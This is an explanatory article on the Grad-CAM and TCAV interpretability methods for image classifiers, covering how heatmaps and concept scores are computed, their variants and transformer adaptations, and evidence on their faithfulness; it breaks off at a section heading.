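# Grad-CAM and TCAV: what heatmaps and concept scores show about an image classifier, and where they mislead

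## What do heatmaps and concept scores each try to explain?

Grad-CAM and TCAV are two methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "zebra" or "fire engine". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which draws a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture that marks the regions supporting the network's score for one class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which produces a number between 0 and 1 that describes how a concept influences the scores for a whole class. A concept is a property that a person can name and illustrate with examples, such as "striped". Both methods work on a trained network without retraining it.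 People often use them to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence or on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property its developers wanted it to learn.

When a network labels a photo of an animal in dry grass "zebra", a Grad-CAM heatmap might be bright over the animal's flank and dark over the grass. This would show where in the picture the support for "zebra" lies, but not whether the stripes, the outline of the belly or the texture of the coat produced it.

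With TCAV, an analyst can test directly whether stripes affect the zebra score. She collects pictures of striped things, such as fabric, awnings and wallpaper, and a second set without the concept, often random pictures. She uses the two sets to find a direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to "striped". Then she takes, say, 100 zebra photos and counts how many get a higher zebra score when the internal state is pushed slightly in that direction. If 92 do, the TCAV score is 0.92. TCAV produces no map, so it does not show where the stripes are in any of the photos.

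### What the methods take from the network

A convolutional network passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer contains many filters, small templates that slide over the layer's input and output a number, called an activation, at every position. The activation is high where the filter's pattern is present. One filter's activations form a grid called its feature map, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes as a map of the presence of one visual pattern. The grids are coarse in the deeper layers, measuring 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used classifier from 2014. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because its filters respond to meaningful patterns, such as object parts, and its grids still record position. The fully connected layers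 after it, in which every unit takes input from all activations at once, lose the position.

TCAV uses the same layer activations but lists them one after another in a single vector. A layer with 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells gives a vector of 100,352 numbers, so each photo is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

At the end of the network each class receives a raw number, the class score (also called the logit). A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

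$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Grad-CAM and TCAV both explain a class's score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated typical pictures of a class. A probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose there are only two classes, and zebra scores 8 and horse scores 7. The zebra probability is 0.73. If the horse score drops to 4, the zebra probability rises to 0.98, although the zebra score has not changed.

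The gradient measures how much the class score would change for a tiny change in each pixel or each activation. Simonyan and colleagues explain its use by way of a simpler model. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show at once how much each pixel counts. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the neighbourhood of one particular photo $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

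$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient. Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to the feature maps instead of the pixels, and TCAV takes it with respect to a layer's activation vector. In each case the approximation holds only close to the photo in question, so it may not predict how the classifier would respond if all of a zebra's stripes were painted out.

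TCAV also needs a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, or a hyperplane in more. The boundary consists of the points $a$ for which $v \cdot a + b = 0$, and the vector $v$, called the normal, is perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues fit such a classifier to the layer's activations for pictures with the concept and pictures without it. Fitting this separate small model doesn't change the network. The normal that points towards the concept side is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and striped pictures have high values on the first while the second doesn't help tell them from other pictures. The CAV for stripes would then point along the first axis. The conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the layer's activations move along the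 CAV. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which that rate is positive.

### From pixel gradients to concepts

The earliest of these heatmaps worked at the level of pixels. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues shaded each pixel by the size of its gradient, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* presented a cruder test, which covers parts of a picture and records how the classifier's output changes. Zhou and colleagues later introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the last feature maps, each weighted by its connection to the class. Those weights exist only in a network that averages every feature map and feeds the averages straight into one linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain standard networks. In most cases, this lowered classification performance by 1 to 2 percentage points.

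Selvaraju and colleagues computed the weights from gradients, so the classifier no longer had to be rebuilt. They also wanted the maps to differ by class. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the pixel-level methods they compared gave nearly identical pictures for both animals, while the Grad-CAM heatmap covered the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV in response to two problems they saw with heatmaps in general. Each map covers only one picture, so a person has to go through many of them by hand to reach a conclusion about a class, and the user can't control which concepts a map picks up. In their example, the heatmap for one cat photo is brighter over the ears than the heatmap for another, but the two maps don't show how important ears are for "cat".

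### One image or a whole class

Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of a network's behaviour over many inputs global. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) states that Grad-CAM applies only to individual predictions and that TCAV provides only global explanations.

Local explanations can easily miss a shortcut that appears in a minority of images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) recounts a well-known example from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photos. About 20% of its "horse" training images carry a watermark, which classifiers have learned to use. Someone who views the heatmaps of five randomly chosen horse photos from that set has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no watermarked photo. Hinns and Martens consider it infeasible to review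 enough heatmaps by hand.

They also criticise global methods, which they say often fail to capture occasional behaviour. De Santis and colleagues raise a related problem for anyone investigating a single error: a class-wide score may not reflect what happened in the one photo that the network got wrong. In the zebra example, a TCAV score of 0.92 means that a push towards "striped" did not raise the zebra score in eight photos, but the score alone does not show which eight.

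Local maps can be combined into a class-wide summary. Hinns and Martens average the heatmap values over named parts of each image and then over many images. For 100 photos of Chihuahuas and a VGG classifier, the eyes ranked as the most important part (the heatmaps came from a method other than Grad-CAM). The averaging requires a second model that first finds and labels the eyes, ears and other parts, because heatmaps contain no such labels.

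### Where and what

A bright patch on a heatmap shows where the network responded, but not what it detected there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examine a network that estimates age from faces. It placed three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps centred on the eyes. Using their own method, which splits a heatmap by the internal filters that contribute to it, they traced the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows, and the oldest mainly to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs.

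Achtibat and colleagues also analysed a photo of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap was strongest on the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but the finer analysis ranked the dotted texture of the plumage as the most relevant feature. Names such as "dots" and "red spot" are their own subjective reading of sample patches, so this result is not ground truth either, but it does show how much a viewer of a plain heatmap has to guess. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM has the same limitation. Their heatmap locates the cat easily but is too coarse to make clear why the network chose "tiger cat".

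With TCAV, the analyst chooses in advance which concept to test. De Santis and colleagues use the example of a golf ball. A heatmap can cover the ball without showing whether the round shape or the dimples mattered, whereas TCAV can test each of them. But the analyst has to think of the right concept. If a network relied on a watermark, testing only for stripes and manes would not reveal it.

De Santis and colleagues point out that because a concept score doesn't show where the concept is in the image, it is hard to check whether a high score really comes from the intended concept. Readers also tend to fill in the location themselves. In an example from *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), a person who receives a concept explanation for a picture may imagine that the whiskers in it were the cause, although the explanation didn't identify any part of the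 picture. Similarly, someone who reads that "striped" matters for "zebra" will probably think of the animal's coat rather than the striped shadow of a fence.

Later methods are meant to provide both kinds of explanation. *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* (2026) weight the feature maps with concept vectors to map where in an image the network detects a concept. The original TCAV does not produce such a map.

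Researchers often describe heatmaps and concept scores as showing what a network "attends to". Kim and colleagues write of networks that pay attention to captions, Selvaraju and colleagues of where the model has to look, and the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) of the region that a network "mostly attended to". These phrases loosely describe influence on the output, not the attention layers of a transformer. A transformer is a different type of network that cuts a picture into patches and, in each attention layer, computes weights for the exchange of information between them. Even in a transformer, those weights don't by themselves explain the classification. A patch can receive high attention without being important for the final class, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*.

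### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

Suppose the zebra network has learned a shortcut and raises the zebra score mostly because of the dry grass. A correct heatmap would then cover the grass, even though it would look wrong next to a misleading one that neatly outlined the animal.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Localisation is how well a heatmap overlaps the labelled object, usually marked by a human annotator with a box or an outline. The heatmap on the grass is faithful but would do badly on plausibility and localisation, while the heatmap on the animal would do well on both but be unfaithful. Eshghi and colleagues make the same point about CAM methods in general, noting that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut.

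Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make an argument about language models that also applies to image models. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it without good reason. They conclude that human opinion should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model they don't understand, and if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made labels, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too, and labels record what the model should have done. By that standard, a good localisation result is weak evidence of faithfulness.

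The same caution applies to concept scores. A high score for "striped" on the zebra class will satisfy anyone who knows what a zebra looks like, but only because it is plausible.

No short explanation can be perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers can say when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. There is no settled way to measure those degrees. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so every test is a proxy that relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Some recent work reports accuracy and faithfulness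 separately. For example, *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tests maps of where a concept appears, scoring their accuracy by overlap with human annotations and their faithfulness by inserting and deleting the parts that the maps rank highest.

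## How does Grad-CAM compute a heatmap?

Grad-CAM takes a trained classifier, one photo and one class. It multiplies each feature map by a number for how strongly the map supports the class, adds the results and lays the sum over the photo. This requires one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that it typically takes about a tenth of the computation needed to cover patches of the photo one by one and rerun the classifier each time.

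### The steps

Grad-CAM first runs the photo through the network. It stores the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of one convolutional layer and the score $S_c$ of the chosen class.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, then computes the gradient of that score with respect to each cell $(i,j)$ of each feature map $k$ in the stored layer. The starting signal is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, so the other scores have no effect on the gradients.

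Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map (196 cells for a grid of 14 by 14), which gives a single weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A positive weight means that a stronger response from filter $k$ would raise the class score, on average over the grid. Grad-CAM uses the weights as a linear approximation of the network's computation between the chosen layer and the score.

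The next step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell and removes the negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the heatmap to show only what supports the class, and they expected negative cells to belong mostly to other categories in the photo.

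The map is as coarse as the layer's grid. On a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, one cell of a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the map to the size of the photo by giving each pixel an average of the nearest cells, weighted by distance. The soft edges of a heatmap therefore come from the interpolation, not from the network. Finally, normalisation subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so the values run from 0 to 1 and can be mapped to a colour scale.

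Grad-CAM works with any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one as the best compromise between capturing what is in the picture and where it is. They computed heatmaps for the class "tiger cat" at different layers of two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and found that the earlier the layer, the worse the map located the cat. Filters in early layers each cover only a small part of the picture and respond to local details that matter more to the next layer than to the class.

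The Grad-CAM paper tested the other design choices on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The test drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and counted an error when the predicted class or the box was wrong. The error rate was 59.7% for standard Grad-CAM and 75.0% without the ReLU. Using the maximum gradient instead of the average made little difference (60.0%). Absolute gradients lowered the error to 58.2%, but the maps looked slightly worse. Most ImageNet photos also show only one class, so a map that confuses classes hardly raises the error in this test. Because these figures measure localisation, they show that the ReLU produces better boxes, but they don't show that the negative values it removes were unimportant to the network.

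### A worked example

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells and the class is "zebra". One filter responds to stripes, which appear at the top left of the photo. The other responds to saddles, and there is one at the bottom right:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradient of the zebra score be 0.5 in every cell of the stripe map and −0.25 in every cell of the saddle map. The averages are then the same numbers, $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.25$, and the weighted sum is

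$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU removes the −0.5, which leaves the heatmap

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

After normalisation, the top left cell is 1 and the others are 0. The saddle lowered the "zebra" score, but its cell in the heatmap looks the same as the two empty ones. A dark area can therefore mean either that nothing there affected the score or that something there lowered it.

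Normalisation also removes the map's absolute scale. If both gradients were ten times smaller, the top-left value would be 0.2 before normalisation but still 1 afterwards, so the coloured picture would be identical. The same red in two heatmaps can therefore represent different amounts of support.

### CAM as a special case

CAM works only for networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, where the score is

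$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F^k + b_c,\qquad F^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

where $F^k$ is the average of map $k$, $w_k^c$ the weight that connects it to the class, and $b_c$ a constant called the bias. CAM draws the map $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$.

Grad-CAM gives the same picture apart from the ReLU. If one cell of map $k$ rises by a small amount, the average $F^k$ rises by $1/Z$ of that amount and the score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, and so is its average:

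$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

In a short companion paper, Selvaraju and colleagues state that the two sets of weights are exactly equal. The derivation in their longer paper includes the factor $1/Z$, but normalisation cancels it, so the final image is the same.

Something else follows from this. Adding up the Grad-CAM map over all cells, before the ReLU, gives

$$\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k=\sum_k w_k^c F^k = S_c-b_c$$

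In the zebra example, the averages of the two maps are 1 and 0.5. If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the class weights are 2 and −1, four times the gradients. The score minus its bias is then $2\times 1-1\times 0.5=1.5$. The cells of the heatmap also add up to $2-0.5=1.5$, so the heatmap shows how the score, apart from the bias, is distributed over the picture.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, for these networks, the heatmap and the score come from the same feature maps and the same weights, so a strongly coloured heatmap does not give a doctor independent confirmation of a high pneumonia score. They also checked the equivalence of CAM and Grad-CAM on eight chest X-rays. After correcting for the factor $Z$, the two differed by at most 0.000015, while the peak of the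 map was 31.25.

The heatmap still shows where the score comes from, since a total of 1.5 could come from one cell or from all four. Whether the map adds up exactly to the score depends on the architecture. In VGG it may not, because several non-linear layers follow the feature maps.

### Guided Grad-CAM and negated gradients

A heatmap of 14 by 14 cells can show where a cat is, but it is too coarse to pick out the whiskers. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, an earlier method that computes gradients all the way down to the pixels. During the backward pass, Guided Backpropagation lets a gradient through a ReLU only where both the gradient and the activation are positive. Its images show sharp edges and textures but, like other pixel-level maps, hardly change with the class being explained.

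Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photo and multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation image, pixel by pixel. The product is zero wherever the heatmap is zero. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, but not the dog.

Selvaraju and colleagues take such details to be the features that matter for the class, but the construction doesn't support so strong a claim. The class determines which region is selected but has little effect on the fine detail inside it. The stripes in the picture may appear because they raised the score for "tiger cat", or because they are strong edges within the region that Grad-CAM selected.

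A smaller change turns Grad-CAM into a map of the evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues put a minus sign in front of every gradient and leave the other steps as they are. In the zebra example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map after the ReLU is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Now only the saddle shows. The weighted sum has changed sign, so this version displays exactly the values that the ordinary heatmap drops. Selvaraju and colleagues call it a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in the marked region should make the network more confident in the class. But the calculation doesn't remove anything, so this is a prediction from the gradient that the analyst would still have to test on an edited photo.

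### Captions and answers as targets

The backward pass can start from any output that has a gradient with respect to the feature maps, not only a class score.

For a captioning model, which writes a sentence about a picture, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the class score with the logarithm of the whole caption's probability. They tested a model that passes the picture through VGG-16 and then generates the words with a recurrent network. For one photo, the heatmap covered the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption but not the unmentioned woman nearby. Unlike a raw class score, a caption's probability also depends on the competing words at each position, so the heatmap can highlight a region because that region makes an alternative word less likely.

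Visual question answering works much like classification. The model receives a picture and a question, scores about 1,000 possible answers, and chooses among them. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" covered its red lower part, the heatmap for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the heatmap for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Another model was asked what a person was hitting and correctly answered "tennis ball", but the heatmap left out the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model had guessed from the context and might be risky to use in practice.

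### Variants that change one step

Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change how the weights are computed, where the maps come from or what the target is. Eshghi and colleagues review 57 CAM-style methods and find that no single weighting rule guarantees heatmaps that are faithful, high-resolution, quick to compute and available for any model. Five variants show the main options.

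*Grad-CAM++* replaces the plain average with a weighted combination of only the positive gradients, giving more weight to cells that contribute strongly. This is meant to handle photos with several objects of the same class, where a plain average can miss evidence that sits in a few cells. In the zebra example, the saddle map has only negative gradients, so its weight would be zero instead of −0.25. The method still relies on gradients, so it has their problems, including saturation. Once a feature has pushed the score about as high as it can, a little more of that feature barely changes the score, so the gradient is near zero even though the feature matters.

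*Score-CAM* doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photo and uses it as a mask, so only the areas where the filter responded remain visible. The network then classifies the masked photo, and the score for the class becomes the map's weight. With the stripe map as the mask, the network would receive only the top left of the photo. This method takes a lot of computation, because a layer with 512 feature maps can need 512 additional forward passes.

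*Ablation-CAM* measures a map's weight by removing the map and recording how much the score changes. In the example with average pooling, setting the stripe map to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting the saddle map to zero raises it by 0.5. The signs agree with the gradients here because the final layer is linear. In a network with further non-linear layers, the effect of removing a map completely can differ from what the gradient predicts, because the gradient describes only a tiny change. Ablation-CAM also needs repeated passes through the network.

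*LayerCAM* gives each cell its own weight. It multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell, if that gradient is positive, and then adds up the maps. The zebra example comes out unchanged because its gradients are uniform. LayerCAM helps in earlier layers, where the grids are finer, because it can produce usable maps there and merge them with those of deeper layers. According to *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024), Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM apply one weight to a whole map, and HiResCAM is the only method analysed there that does not.

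*Finer-CAM* changes the target and leaves the weighting alone. It explains the difference between the score for the chosen class and the score for a similar one. Suppose "tiger" has a gradient of 0.5 on the stripe map, the same as "zebra", and −0.5 on the saddle map. For the difference, zebra minus tiger, the gradients are 0 and 0.25, and the heatmap becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

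The stripes vanish because they support both classes equally. The saddle counts against "zebra" in the ordinary calculation, but it counts even more against "tiger", so it is evidence for zebra over tiger. The two heatmaps describe different quantities, so neither is wrong. Finer-CAM changes only the target, so it works with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or LayerCAM. Eshghi and colleagues report that it improves localisation on photos of bird species and car models, but that it works best when the two classes look similar.

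### What replaces the feature maps in a vision transformer

A vision transformer splits an image into patches instead of sliding filters over it. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, cuts a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. Twelve blocks, one after another, then update all 197 tokens. In each block, an attention layer exchanges information between the tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. In the standard design, the class scores depend only on the class token from the last block.

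To apply Grad-CAM, researchers take the tokens at some point in the network, leave out the class token and arrange the remaining patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid. The first number in every token forms one grid, the second number forms another, and so on. These 768 grids replace the feature maps, and the two Grad-CAM equations work as before.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, stress that this arrangement of the tokens serves only to display the result and does not imply that the transformer keeps its information in spatial order. Each attention layer mixes the tokens, so a token from a deep layer may describe much more than its own patch. A bright cell therefore shows that the token at that position supports the class, not necessarily that the pixels there do.

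There is also no single obvious place from which to take the tokens. Wall and colleagues list six candidates within each block:

- the normalised tokens that enter the attention layer
- the attention weights
- the outputs of the separate attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights)
- the normalised tokens that enter the feed-forward network
- the output of the feed-forward network
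- the output of the whole block

The analyst can average the gradients over the patch tokens or use the gradient at the class token. Twelve blocks, six places in each block and these two gradient options already allow 144 heatmaps for one photo and one class.

Some of these options produce a blank heatmap when the score depends only on the class token and the weights are averages over patches. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are zero. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore take the tokens just before the attention layer of the last block, as do Chapagai and colleagues. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives a formula for the patch tokens at the end of the last feed-forward network. That formula can produce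 a meaningful map only if the final classifier uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them.

The original CAM is enough for transformers that average their patch tokens and feed the average into a linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the class weights can be applied directly to each token in these models. The average of the resulting map over all patches equals the class score minus its bias, although each token may already contain information from the whole picture.

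Other researchers have developed methods specifically for transformers. Eshghi and colleagues describe relevance propagation, which starts from the class and passes relevance backwards through the attention layers and the connections that skip them. The method is meant to keep the total relevance constant. It needs rules for each component of the network, so it is harder to apply to a new architecture than Grad-CAM.

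### Image-text models

CLIP, a model that combines images and text, has one network for each and computes how similar their outputs are. Grad-CAM can use this similarity as the target and the image network's activations as the feature maps, so the heatmap depends on the wording of the text. Score-CAM is slow on CLIP because it has to run its masking step on many feature maps. A method called gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most important maps and runs the masking step only on those. Eshghi and colleagues report that this is about eight times faster.

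BLIP, another image-text model, has cross-attention layers in which the words of a text draw information from the patches of a picture. Each attention head $h$ has a table of weights $M^h$, with one row for each word and one column for each patch. Wall and colleagues show how to turn the row for word $j$ into a heatmap:

$$L_{j,i}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\,M^h_{j,i}\Big)$$

Here the attention heads serve as the feature maps. The weight $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the gradient of the target, such as the score for "this text matches this picture", averaged over all patches in that row. Each word gets its own map. After this step, the layer's outputs have one entry per word and none per patch, so they no longer form a picture. When Wall and colleagues tried the method on BLIP, the highlighted region changed considerably with both the word and the layer. In later layers, the gradients for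 ordinary words may vanish, and the analyst then has to use the weights from the text's class token.

### How well the transformer maps work

Wall and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by computing ViT-B/16's maps for a single photo of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly. Some maps covered the dog, others covered its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. An author could therefore pick the most convincing of more than 100 maps and truthfully call it Grad-CAM. One photo cannot show which version is most faithful, and Wall and colleagues do not claim that it does.

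Most papers do not give enough detail to rule this out. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, selected from about 550 candidates in a few openly accessible venues. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified the adaptation or explicitly based it on earlier work that had applied the method to transformers. Another 17 referred only to a software library, which provides an implementation but no theoretical justification.

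Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photos. They measured how much of each heatmap's total brightness fell inside the exact outline of the object; a random map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 0.56 on the transformer ViT-B/16, so by this measure it worked almost as well on the transformer. It scored only 0.27 on the larger of two versions of EfficientViT, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the low score to attention that gives every position access to the whole picture, which leaves the final features more evenly spread. Their measurements of 20 images fit that explanation but do not isolate the cause.

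The maps for ViT-B/16 were also much less stable. Nishankar and colleagues altered the photos slightly and measured how much the heatmaps changed. For Grad-CAM, the average change was 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 1.94 on ViT-B/16. For Grad-CAM++, it was 0.19 and 17.2, although a few extreme cases inflate the second figure. Stability also depends on the type of transformer. Grad-CAM was slightly more stable on Swin, which restricts attention to local windows and ends in a spatial grid, than on ResNet-50.

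Chapagai and colleagues also took the tokens from the same place in ViT-B/16, but Grad-CAM localised less well on their chest X-rays than it had on everyday photos. They measured chest concentration, which is the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so an even spread gives 1. For the findings that the model reported, the median was between 0.98 and 1.21, depending on the hospital and on whether the finding was correct, compared with 1.55 to 1.67 for a convolutional network. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP, two other explanation methods, with a rank correlation in chest concentration of 0.08 to 0.22. LIME and SHAP correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62. Agreement between methods does not prove that either is faithful, but Chapagai and colleagues considered Grad-CAM weak enough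 on this model to use LIME and SHAP as their reference instead.

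## How closely do Grad-CAM heatmaps follow what the network uses?

Researchers have tested Grad-CAM in two main ways. Some tests compare the heatmap with the labelled object, which measures localisation. Others alter the photo or the network and check whether the class score or the heatmap changes as it should, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Grad-CAM does fairly well on many of these tests, but a map that explains nothing can pass some of them.

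### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet with a standard VGG-16. They derived each box from the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum, and counted a guess as wrong if either the class or the box was wrong. With one guess per photo (top-1), the error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses (top-5), it was 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 45.14% for CAM. Grad-CAM's top-1 error was clearly lower than that of two other methods that also work on the unmodified VGG-16. The error was 61.12% for boxes from pixel gradients and 70.92% for c-MWP, an earlier method that traces the winning units for a class back through the network.

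Grad-CAM's small top-1 lead over CAM comes from its more accurate classifier. The rebuilt network that CAM needs misclassified 33.40% of the photos, while the ordinary VGG-16 used with Grad-CAM misclassified 30.38%. Subtracting these shares from the top-1 errors leaves the photos with the right class but the wrong box. These were 26.1% of all photos for Grad-CAM and 23.8% for CAM, so CAM drew slightly better boxes.

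Another test, the pointing game, counts a hit if the brightest point of a heatmap falls on an object of the right class. Selvaraju and colleagues added an option to reject a class. They drew heatmaps for a network's five most likely classes and rejected any class whose heatmap maximum was below a threshold. A rejection counted as a hit if the object was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The threshold requires raw heatmap values, because normalisation sets the maximum of every map to 1, so part of this result depends on information missing from the usual coloured picture.

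Both tests measure localisation, and a method can localise well without explaining why the network chose a class. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) introduced a heatmap built from the principal components of the convolutional features, which are the main patterns in which those features vary. It doesn't use the layers that turn the features into class scores, so its map is the same for "cat" and "dog" and can't explain why the network chose one of them. Yet its localisation error on the VGG-16 benchmark was 47.67%, almost nine points lower than Grad-CAM's.

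The opposite case, a faithful map that localises badly, may have occurred in medicine. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) describes a network that detects 80 abnormalities in chest scans. For atherosclerosis of the large blood vessels, one HiResCAM heatmap highlighted the fat in the patient's body wall instead of the vessel. Overweight people have a higher risk of atherosclerosis, so the network may have learned to use body fat as a shortcut.

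To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heatmaps with occlusion maps, made by masking the photo patch by patch. Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the patches in the same order of importance and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photos from PASCAL VOC, the average correlations were:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|
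| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. The figures support this only for the three other methods in the table and on this one measure, and a rank correlation of 0.254 is still low. Its square is 0.065, so the order of the patches in one map accounts for only about 6.5% of the variation in their order in the other. Someone who used the heatmap to guess which patch would change the score most would often be wrong.

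Part of the gap may come from the occlusion maps. In the networks that CAM requires, the heatmap's cells add up exactly to the class score minus its bias, yet CAM's correlation with occlusion was even lower than Grad-CAM's. Masking also misses evidence that appears more than once. If a zebra's neck stripes and flank stripes are each enough for a high zebra score, masking either set changes the score little, and the occlusion map makes both look unimportant. A grey or black patch can also change the score by adding edges that weren't in the photo.

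Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison for visual question answering, using maps of where people looked when they answered the question. Over 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.136 with the human maps, compared with zero for random maps. This slight agreement with human viewers is relevant to the heatmaps' plausibility, but not to their faithfulness.

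### The "airliner" photo

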